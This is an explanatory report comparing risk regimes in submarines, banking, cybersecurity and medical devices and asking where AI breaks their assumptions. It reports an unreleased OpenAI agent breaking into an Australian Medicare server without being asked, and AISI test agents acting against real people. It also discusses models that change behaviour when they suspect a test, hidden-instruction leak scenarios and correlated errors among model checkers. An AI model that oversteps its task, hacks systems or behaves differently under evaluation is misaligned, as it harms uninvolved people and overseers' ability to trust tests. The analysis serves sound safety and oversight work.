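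Certification depends on what the Navy calls "objective quality evidence", meaning records that someone else can verify, such as test results and a worker's signed form for each weld. Even a perfect weld does not count without this paperwork. Touzet and colleagues report that the programme does not certify submarines on probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them in this way. Submarine engineers still use such estimates for risks from technology with no track record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

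The programme also divides power among three independent offices. Program managers look after cost and schedule. Technical authorities set the requirements and decide whether to allow exceptions. A safety office audits everyone, including the Navy's headquarters. A manager who is running late therefore cannot waive a requirement. The White House's 2024 framework for AI, by contrast, allowed an agency's own chief AI officer to waive the minimum practices for a system the agency wanted to use.

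The official who certifies a submarine must also hear and resolve any dissenting opinions before the submarine goes to sea for trials, and a further review follows before it can operate without restrictions. After any later work on a critical part, the crew or shipyard has to document the work and restore the part to its certified condition. The submarine therefore has to keep matching its certificate, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can remain valid after a supplier replaces its AI model.

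The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. According to Thresher Base, a submariners' association, it lost only one in the next 50 years, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan adds that SUBSAFE would not have prevented whatever sank the Scorpion.

The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the Navy was already getting safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, about one every six years. Even at that lower rate, the Navy could have expected about eight losses in the programme's first 50 years. Better designs and training must explain some of the difference, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

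The programme's success led to complacency, which the Navy found when it reviewed the programme in the mid-1980s. Staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had set up the independent safety office in 1985 to tighten compliance. Other organisations have tried to learn from the programme's results. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes how a NASA team began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 and issued an interim report that December, six weeks before the space shuttle Columbia broke up.

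### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed safety threshold gives an organisation no reason to make a system safer once it meets the threshold. Many British safety rules therefore require companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep adding safeguards until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring. The idea goes back to a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner. Parliament made a version of it a general duty of employers in 1974, when Britain was moving from detailed safety rules towards making companies responsible for their own risks.

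The word "grossly" favours safety. Suppose a safeguard would cost £300,000 and prevent harm worth £200,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a company would struggle to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. The company could make that argument if the safeguard cost £5 million. The law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

British regulators combine the rule with limits. They normally treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial activity, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

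An agency could use the same approach for its watchlist tool. Suppose the limit is 50 wrongful listings per million people and the tool produces 45. The threshold alone would require nothing more, but an ALARP rule would make the agency add a date-of-birth check if that would cut the figure to 15 for a few thousand dollars.

ALARP depends on someone outside the company who can challenge its figures, since a company that wants to avoid a safeguard can overstate the safeguard's cost or understate the risk. Miller, in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, goes further and would stop using predicted risks altogether. After a twenty-year study of errors in such calculations, he concludes that they distort people's understanding and take effort away from well-reasoned arguments that a risk is as low as it should be. He is right that analysts have plenty of freedom to get the answer they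 want. But deciding whether a cost is "grossly disproportionate" means comparing it with the safety gained, which is hard to do without at least a rough idea of how much safety the money would buy.

### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Since 2013, international aviation standards have also required organisations such as airlines to run a safety management system. This is a planned way of finding and controlling hazards across the whole organisation, whereas certification applies to the aircraft. It normally has four parts: commitment from senior managers, risk management, monitoring of results, and training and communication. It resembles the ISO 31000 framework with safety as the objective, so evidence that it works would be encouraging for AI frameworks with the same structure.

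There is little evidence on whether safety management systems work. Thomas (2012) wrote *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* for Australia's transport safety investigators. He searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, but only 37 had relevant measurements of safety. Most of these were about ordinary workplace injuries. Three were about aviation, two about shipping and none about railways.

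The better results came from factories and chemical plants. Two studies found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems, though careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification. Nearly half of the 37 studies measured safety only through people's own reports, often in the same survey that asked about the management system, so an employee's good mood could raise both ratings. The one randomised trial did not measure whether safety had improved.

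Only four studies had objective data on industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic, and their findings were inconsistent. In one, scores from a standard audit of safety management did not predict injuries or leaks of hazardous material. Another, of American companies, found little connection between everyday injury rates and major accidents. Having few minor incidents may therefore be very weak evidence that an organisation is safe from disaster.

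Thomas nevertheless concludes that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, which is more than his evidence supports. De Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026) overstate the evidence further in *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, citing his review as showing improvements in aviation, shipping and rail, although it contained no rail studies.

Their own review covers patient safety in five countries. Only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted a safety management system, which all its public hospitals had to introduce between 2008 and 2012. Preventable harm to patients fell by 45%. After researchers adjusted for changes in the mix of patients and similarities among patients within each hospital, the fall was 30% and no longer statistically significant. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method*, a plan for a later hospital study,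 cites a fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, also about 30%, but describes it as significant.

Even a clear decline would have been hard to attribute to the management system. Dutch hospitals introduced it alongside guidelines on ten specific dangers, such as operating on the wrong patient, and the evaluation covered the whole programme, so the guidelines could have caused most of the decline.

Better studies are difficult because accidents are rare. Suppose a country's airlines have a fatal crash every five years on average, and safety management systems would cut that rate in half. The chance of a decade without a fatal crash would be about 37% with the systems and 14% without them. Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence that the systems worked.

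Defenders of these management systems point to the industries' overall safety records. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes low accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and defence as a testament to safety engineering. They surely are, but those industries also have certification rules, independent investigators and decades of improvements in equipment, so their records can't show how much the management systems contribute. Thomas mentions another defence, that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The argument is convincing for some components, since no trial is needed to know that a company that never investigates its accidents will probably repeat them. It is weaker for the whole package, which Thomas describes as having grown out of a "haphazard collection" of good practices.

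He also suspects that adding components may do harm, because each new one takes time and money from the others and nobody knows which ones matter most. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has since begun a *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, after several investigations found significant problems with how airlines and other aviation organisations were using these systems.

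## How do cybersecurity, banking and medicine manage software and models that change?

A submarine keeps much the same design for decades, so the Navy has time for a slow review whenever a shipyard alters a critical part. Software may change every week. A statistical model can also get worse even if nobody alters it, because the customers, patients or attackers it describes have changed. Cybersecurity officials, bank supervisors and medical regulators have therefore had to decide which changes need a new review and which can go ahead without one.

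### Authorisation to operate

US federal agencies must take their computer systems through a process that NIST calls the Risk Management Framework, which is older than its voluntary AI framework and easy to confuse with it. The full text is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), better known as SP 800-37. In a short guide to its seven steps, NIST (2024) describes them as suitable for any type of system, new or existing. For the message classifier, they would go roughly like this:

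1. Prepare: the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and lists the safeguards its network already provides.
2. Categorise: staff rate the damage as low, moderate or high if outsiders read the data, altered it or made it unavailable. A leak of intercepted messages would probably rate high.
3. Select: they take the standard set of safeguards for that rating from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue, and adjust it to fit.
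4. Implement: engineers put the safeguards in place and record how.
5. Assess: assessors test whether the safeguards work and write up the failures.
6. Authorise: a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. Monitor: staff watch for changes in the system and its attackers, and keep the official informed.

The person who signs is the "authorising official", a government executive senior enough to answer for the result. The official receives the security plan, the assessors' findings and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and may approve the system, attach conditions or refuse. Staff can do the preparation, but only the official can make and sign the decision. The official cannot also be the system's owner. By signing, the official accepts risk on behalf of the agency and of other organisations and individuals whom a breach might hurt.

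Intelligence agencies already work this way under Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2008. The directive replaced their own security rules with standards written by NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems. It also encourages agencies to accept each other's assessments, so that the CIA doesn't have to retest a system the NSA has already examined. Under Directive 503, an AI tool on a classified network needs an authorisation to operate, regardless of what happens to Directive 505, the AI directive.

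But the authorisation covers only security. The classifier could be authorised while missing 36 important messages a year, because none of the ratings in step 2 depends on whether its output is correct.

The same gap affects updates. NIST calls for a new decision after a "significant change", one likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. A new operating system or credible news that an attacker is targeting the agency could qualify. If engineers retrain the classifier and run it on the same servers with the same access, the security staff could reasonably treat the update as routine, even if the classifier now misses twice as many messages.

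Agencies once had to renew each authorisation at least every three years. Since 2016 the White House budget office has steered them towards "ongoing authorisation", in which the official regularly reviews monitoring results instead of waiting for an expiry date. Agencies have not always done this. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for its own version of the process, which it criticised for relying on static checklists and manual work.

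### Security safeguards for AI

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI through "overlays", which adjust the standard safeguards for a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* covers generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The message classifier would count as predictive AI.

The work is behind schedule. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with drafts of the first two by the end of June and final versions of all five in 2027. As of its 20 October update, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a concept paper and the January outline but no public draft. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, although agents are probably where guidance is needed most.

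Under NIST's outline, an organisation would analyse the likely impact on security before changing a model. NIST also proposes separate test environments, limits on who may make changes, and procedures for failing safely. It wrote the outline for systems with a moderate impact rating, although it says it will revisit this, so an agency whose system has a high rating would need to add safeguards itself. Like the process they belong to, the overlays cover security and don't set standards for accuracy.

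In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said that it supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is a good argument against treating one security review as permanent, but it doesn't establish which updates are large enough to need a new signature from an authorising official.

### Model risk in banking

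Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, two of the main US bank supervisors, issued joint guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, became the standard reference on the subject.

Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory that recorded each model's purpose and who was responsible for it. The people who validated a model had not built it and had no stake in its approval. They examined its theory and data, then compared its predictions with what happened. Banks were also supposed to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes.

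Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default this year, but 320 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But a recession makes many people default at once, which is the banking equivalent of a common-cause failure. The validators have to work out whether the model is faulty or was sound until the economy changed. Either way, the bank shouldn't keep using it unchanged.

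SR 11-7's best-known idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get things changed. According to the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst may be competent enough to find a flaw in a profitable trading model, but she lacks influence if the head of trading can ignore her.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps the inventory, validation, effective challenge and comparison with outcomes, but in a softer form.

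The old guidance set no minimum bank size (Management Solutions, 2026), whereas the new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not require an annual review, and the timing of validation depends on the model and how often it changes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it takes extra care over the model's limitations. Supervisors promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

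The new text puts less weight on formal independence, on the grounds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank arranges its departments. A separate validation team can indeed be useless, but an outside examiner will find rigour much harder to judge than reporting lines, which take an afternoon to check.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The supervisors planned to ask banks for information about both, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). So a bank had guidance for a model that scores loan applications, but for a chatbot that discusses those applications with customers, it had only a general instruction to govern it appropriately.

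Others began to fill the gap in the autumn. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. The OCC followed in November with the framework for its own examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It suggests that banks classify a system by its possible consequences and by how much authority people have given it. By that measure, a simple rule-following program that can move money, which SR 26-2 would not count as a model, may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

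According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system whenever it changes materially and monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance. Both steps are optional because the OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements.

### Measuring losses in the tail

A bank's average investment performance is a poor guide to whether one terrible day could ruin it. Banks often use value-at-risk (VaR) to measure the risk of large losses. A one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those worst days.

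Suppose two trading desks operate for 1,000 days. On 990 of those days, neither desk loses more than $10 million, and each loses exactly $10 million on a few of them.

| | The other 10 days | 99% VaR | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A | Loses $12 million each day | $10 million | $12 million |
| Desk B | Loses $12 million on nine days and $500 million on one | $10 million | $60.8 million |

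The desks have the same VaR, but Desk B could bankrupt the bank. A manager who must keep VaR under a limit can even increase the danger by choosing investments that very rarely lose money but lose a great deal when they do.

Expected shortfall shows the difference only if the bad day is in the data. If Desk B's huge loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day, a year's record of 250 trading days will miss it 78% of the time, and the two desks will then look almost identical on both measures.

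Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Many banks estimated VaR from a few calm years, and some also assumed that price changes followed a bell curve, which makes extreme days very rare. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, described moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. On a bell curve, a fall of even seven standard deviations should happen about once in three billion years of trading, so it was sensible to conclude that price changes did not follow one.

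The Swiss bank UBS lost about $19 billion on American home loans in 2007. It had protected some of its mortgage securities against only the first few per cent of losses, but its risk systems treated them as fully protected, so they added very little to its VaR. Better statistics would not have been enough, because expected shortfall would have missed these securities too.

In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace value at risk (VaR) with expected shortfall when calculating how much capital banks need against trading losses. It kept VaR for checking models against results, because a bank can count the days on which it lost more than the model predicted. If a 99% VaR is correct, there should be two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. Up to four put the model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the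 bank must usually hold more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume the model is faulty.

This gives banks an automatic trigger for review, but it is fairly imprecise. A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model that lets through twice as many bad days as it should still stays in the green zone in about 44% of years. The test works only because banks learn at the end of each day how much they lost.

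### Benefit and risk in medicine

Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefit outweighs a residual risk only if the risk is above the manufacturer's limit and reducing it further is not practicable. The White House's 2024 framework for AI, by contrast, made comparing benefits and risks its main test.

Suppose a company makes software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. It catches 92% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 8% of other scans. In 10,000 scans with 100 collapsed lungs, 92 patients get faster treatment. The other 8 wait longer than they would without the software, because it puts 92 correctly flagged scans and 792 wrongly flagged ones ahead of theirs.

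Most doctors would probably accept that trade, as long as radiologists still read every scan the same day. But the total doesn't show that the benefit and the harm fall on different patients, so a company's analysis is incomplete if it counts only the 92.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every few months could spend most of its time waiting for the FDA. In December 2022 Congress therefore confirmed that the FDA could approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

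The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. For the X-ray software, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model up to four times a year on new scans from adults |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of training, of which 400 show a collapsed lung. Release it only if it catches at least 92%, wrongly flags at most 8%, and does not lose more than 3 percentage points in its catch rate on any make of X-ray machine |
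| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the model worse on older machines. Separate results for each make should reveal this |

In the spring the company retrains the model. The new version catches 380 of the 400 collapsed lungs (95%) and wrongly flags only 6% of the other scans. But on scans from one older make of machine, it catches 30 of 40 collapsed lungs (75%), whereas the previous version caught 36 (90%). The company therefore can't release the update, even though it is better on average. It has to keep the old version running, find more scans from that make of machine and try again.

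The example also shows how a plan can go wrong. With only 40 scans from that machine, each extra miss lowers the catch rate by 2.5 points, so two chance misses would block a good update. If the company keeps retraining and testing on the same 2,000 scans, a bad version may eventually pass by luck. A good plan would include more scans from each machine and replace the test set from time to time.

The company would need a new submission to the FDA to use the software on children or to let it rule out a collapsed lung without a radiologist, because neither change is in the plan. It would also have to go back to the FDA to lower the 92% pass mark. The company is therefore held to a limit that it proposed before it saw the results and that an outside regulator accepted, which is more than any of the general AI frameworks require.

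### Which changes trigger a new review?

| | Cybersecurity | Banking | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change likely to affect security or privacy, a new threat, or an expiry date | A material change, or results outside the bank's limits | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it |
| Who first judges the change | The system's owner and security staff | The bank | The manufacturer |
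| Who can refuse it | The authorising official | The bank's managers, or supervisors if the practice is unsafe | The FDA |

If a supplier replaced the language model inside a product overnight, a government security team might see no significant change, as long as the new model had the same access to the same data. For a bank, SR 26-2 doesn't cover language models, but the OCC's framework allows the product to be reassessed. A medical manufacturer would normally need the FDA's approval before the swap, unless its plan allowed it.

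Medicine has the strictest rule, but it would not suit some changes in cybersecurity and banking. Attackers can exploit a newly published software flaw within hours, so waiting months for permission to fix it would be dangerous. The FDA accepts this and generally lets manufacturers install routine security patches without a new submission.

A weakness in all three fields is that the organisation making a change usually decides first whether it is big enough to matter. Small changes can also add up. Suppose the agency reviews its message classifier only when an update lowers the catch rate by a full percentage point. Twelve monthly updates that each lowered it by half a point would take it from 98% to 92% without a review, and the misses would rise from about 36 a year to 146. The solution is to compare each version with the one the official originally approved, or with a fixed minimum such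 as the 92% in the X-ray plan.

### When the data are missing

Nobody has a reliable count of cyber attacks, because victims conceal some breaches and never notice others. Old figures are also a poor guide to future attacks, because attackers adapt. NIST's process partly avoids the problem by basing the initial set of safeguards on the damage a breach would do, regardless of how likely it is. This resembles the deterministic analysis that nuclear engineers use.

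Security teams also use threat modelling, which Touzet and colleagues describe as tracing the path to harm, assuming an adversary intends to cause it. Many also hire people to attack their systems. These tests can reveal real weaknesses, but they can't show that a system is secure, because other attackers, or the same ones with more time, might still get in.

Putting a price on the risk is harder. If a breach would cost $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 million a year. But if experts' estimates of that chance run from 1% to 20%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $200,000 to $4 million a year. In October NIST proposed that organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can weigh them against other risks (*Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026), though this would not make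 the estimates more accurate.

Banking supervisors have tried requiring precise estimates from scarce data. Under earlier Basel rules, large banks could use their own models to estimate how much they might lose from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. The rules required only five years of a bank's own loss records, which banks supplemented with other firms' losses and expert judgement. The results were complex and hard to compare, and in 2017 the Basel Committee replaced these models with a standard formula. For big economic shocks, supervisors use stress tests instead. The Federal Reserve, for example, describes a severe recession, with unemployment of about 10%, and calculates whether each large bank would have enough capital left. It doesn't need to know how likely the recession is, but a bank can still fail in a kind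 of crisis that supervisors didn't consider.

Medical trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms. If 300 patients use a device and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that can't estimate a probability lists the possible consequences and works from those. For cybersecurity risks, the FDA looks at how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor guide to how often anyone will try.

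Manufacturers must also tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning of them. These reports depend on somebody connecting the harm to the device. If a patient with a collapsed lung dies while their scan is waiting to be read, the hospital may blame a busy night and never suspect the software that put other scans first.

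## Where does AI break the assumptions behind these frameworks?

The risk cycle works when people can list what might go wrong, estimate how often it will happen, compare the estimate with a limit, add safeguards that don't all fail together, and notice later changes. General-purpose AI models make each of these steps harder. A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 involved most of these difficulties.

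### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during training, an unreleased OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

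The agent got the website's server to carry out instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, and the Australian government did not find out for almost three months.

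| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare website |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox |
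| 15 September | The agency confirms that the website has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discloses it at the United Nations |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to report an incident it had already written up, and did so through an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The company also said the internal model lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that new measures were in place to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full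 public glare* (2026).

OpenAI's models had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident of its own in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During a test of hacking skills, its agents took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the task.

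### Identification: the list has no end

Engineers can list the ways a pump might fail because they designed it to do one job. A general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a program or look for weaknesses in a website, depending on what its users ask for. People also can't look for faults by reading the model's design. Developers make a model by fitting billions or trillions of internal numbers to data, and Touzet and colleagues point out that this leaves them without a complete blueprint of its logic.

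The list of possible inputs is just as open-ended, so a security team can add each new attack to its list but can't list them all. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". This request could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers exploit this ambiguity by putting a harmful request into a poem, a role-play or a rare dialect, or by working up to it through a series of innocent-looking messages.

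Managers may not know what their staff use AI for. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre surveyed public bodies for its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), and respondents were concerned about ungoverned use of AI tools. A risk register that covers only approved tools would leave out these uses.

A careful team probably wouldn't have foreseen the Medicare break-in if it had listed risks by task, because research on medical spending sounds harmless. But if it had asked what the agent could reach, it would have noticed that the agent had hacking skills and an internet connection, and would have put breaking into somebody's server near the top of the list.

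For this reason, cybersecurity has the most useful approach to identifying risks. NIST's security process starts with the damage a breach would do, whatever the cause. An agency could similarly assess the damage an agent could do with each account and connection it has. Medical regulators narrow the problem by clearing a device for a stated use. That works well for software that only reads chest X-rays, but it would have worked badly for OpenAI's agent, even though its task was also narrow and legitimate.

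### Analysis: nothing to put in the fault tree

A nuclear analyst can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody has such records for the parts of a language model, because those parts don't have separate jobs that they either do or fail to do. An analyst can draw a fault tree for the whole system, with the model as one box, but still needs a failure probability for that box.

Developers usually offer test scores instead, but a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. A test of OpenAI's agent might have shown that it was good at finding flaws in websites. The score would have been the same whether or not the agent had an internet connection, but the agent could not have broken into the Medicare site without one.

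Scores also depend on how testers word their prompts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when AISI measured how far a model tells users what they want to hear, results differed by 24 percentage points between prompts worded as questions and prompts worded in other ways. An agency whose analysts type statements could see quite different behaviour from what a supplier's test report describes.

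A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The effect on safety results is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests that includes robot control, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others, but suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated evaluation, then went ahead anyway. Suppose suspicion did cause the gap between 24% and 39%, and a model suspected a test 29% of the time during testing but never in ordinary use. Testers would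 then measure an unsafe rate of about 35%, while the rate in ordinary use would be 39%.

Banks partly address this by comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes once the model is in use. This evidence comes from real work, so a supplier's choice of test questions can't distort it, and models are less likely to treat the work as a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs that a model recognized a test in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

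But the banking method needs errors that are frequent and visible. A bank finds out which borrowers default. An agency can find out whether a translation was wrong if someone who speaks the language checks it, but it may never learn which threat its classifier missed. Ideally, an agent would never leak anything, so the agency would have no data on leaks.

### Evaluation: when the estimate is wider than the question

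Suppose an agency will accept at most one serious leak in 100 years from an AI agent that reads a million documents a year. An attacker may have hidden an instruction, such as "send the case files to this address", in a document that comes from outside the agency. A leak happens only if the agent reads such a document and obeys the instruction, and the network filter lets the message out. The agency's experts estimate a range for how likely each step is.

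| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a hidden instruction, per year | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that the agent obeys | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that the filter fails | 1% | 10% |
| **Leaks per year** | **0.0001** | **2** |

The answer is between one leak in 10,000 years and two leaks a year. Multiplying all the low figures together exaggerates the uncertainty, because the experts are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time. If each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and the experts' errors are unrelated, the 90% interval for the result runs from about one leak in 1,400 years to one in four years. The limit of one in 100 years is close to the middle, so officials can cite part of the range to support either using the agent or rejecting it.

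More testing can help with the second row. If the agent obeys none of 3,000 hidden instructions in a test, its true rate is probably below 0.1%, and even the worst case then falls to one leak in 100 years. But this holds only for the kinds of instruction the testers thought of, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

The nuclear industry's deterministic analysis works better for this problem than any threshold does. The agency would assume that the agent obeys every hidden instruction, then ask whether the files could still get out. If the agent has no route to any outside network, the files can't get out that way, and an engineer can check that there is no route without estimating anything. The US Navy certifies submarines in a similar way.

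Touzet and colleagues found that all five of the industries they studied combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, and they recommend the same for AI. They also argue that the opacity of current models is an obstacle to firm guarantees, and call for research into provably safe models. That research would be valuable, but an agency can already get some guarantees about a model's surroundings. These guarantees make the model less useful. For example, an agent with no outside connection can't look anything up on the internet.

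### Treatment: safeguards that make the same mistakes

One safeguard for an AI model is a second model that checks its work. The second check on the message classifier was an example, and its value depended on whether the two tools made independent errors. Researchers have since measured how much language models share errors, and the results are discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, compared the answers of more than 350 models. One of its datasets has 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a larger dataset, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models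 also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less protection than it expects from having two suppliers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak applicants whom every good recruiter would turn down, so the 20% is not an error rate. Still, an innocent traveller could face the same problem if several agencies' tools all flag the same harmless travel pattern.

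Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more similar models would never raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

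The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven. This error rate matters most for an agency, because nobody rechecks a unanimous verdict.

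These numbers may not apply directly to other tasks. The "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the errors were defensible. Companies have also released stronger models since. How often models fail together also varies a lot by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. But at least one model correctly answered each of the 130 graduate-level science questions.

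According to the same paper, the correlation between each pair of models does not determine how often all of them fail together, so joint failures have to be counted directly. For the message classifier, this means running both checks on the same large set of important messages and recording how many get past both.

Among the older fields, nuclear power has the best-developed treatment of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Its analysts estimate these failures explicitly, and its rules call for safeguards of different kinds. For AI, a fixed rule that blocks certain network connections, or a person, might count as a different kind of safeguard, but a model from another company probably would not.

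### Treatment: reviewers who trust the machine

People make different mistakes from models, at least until they see the model's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an analyst approves an innocent name because the tool suggested it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

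The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The task was much simpler than intelligence analysis, and trained analysts might do better, but they also have deadlines and hundreds of names to get through.

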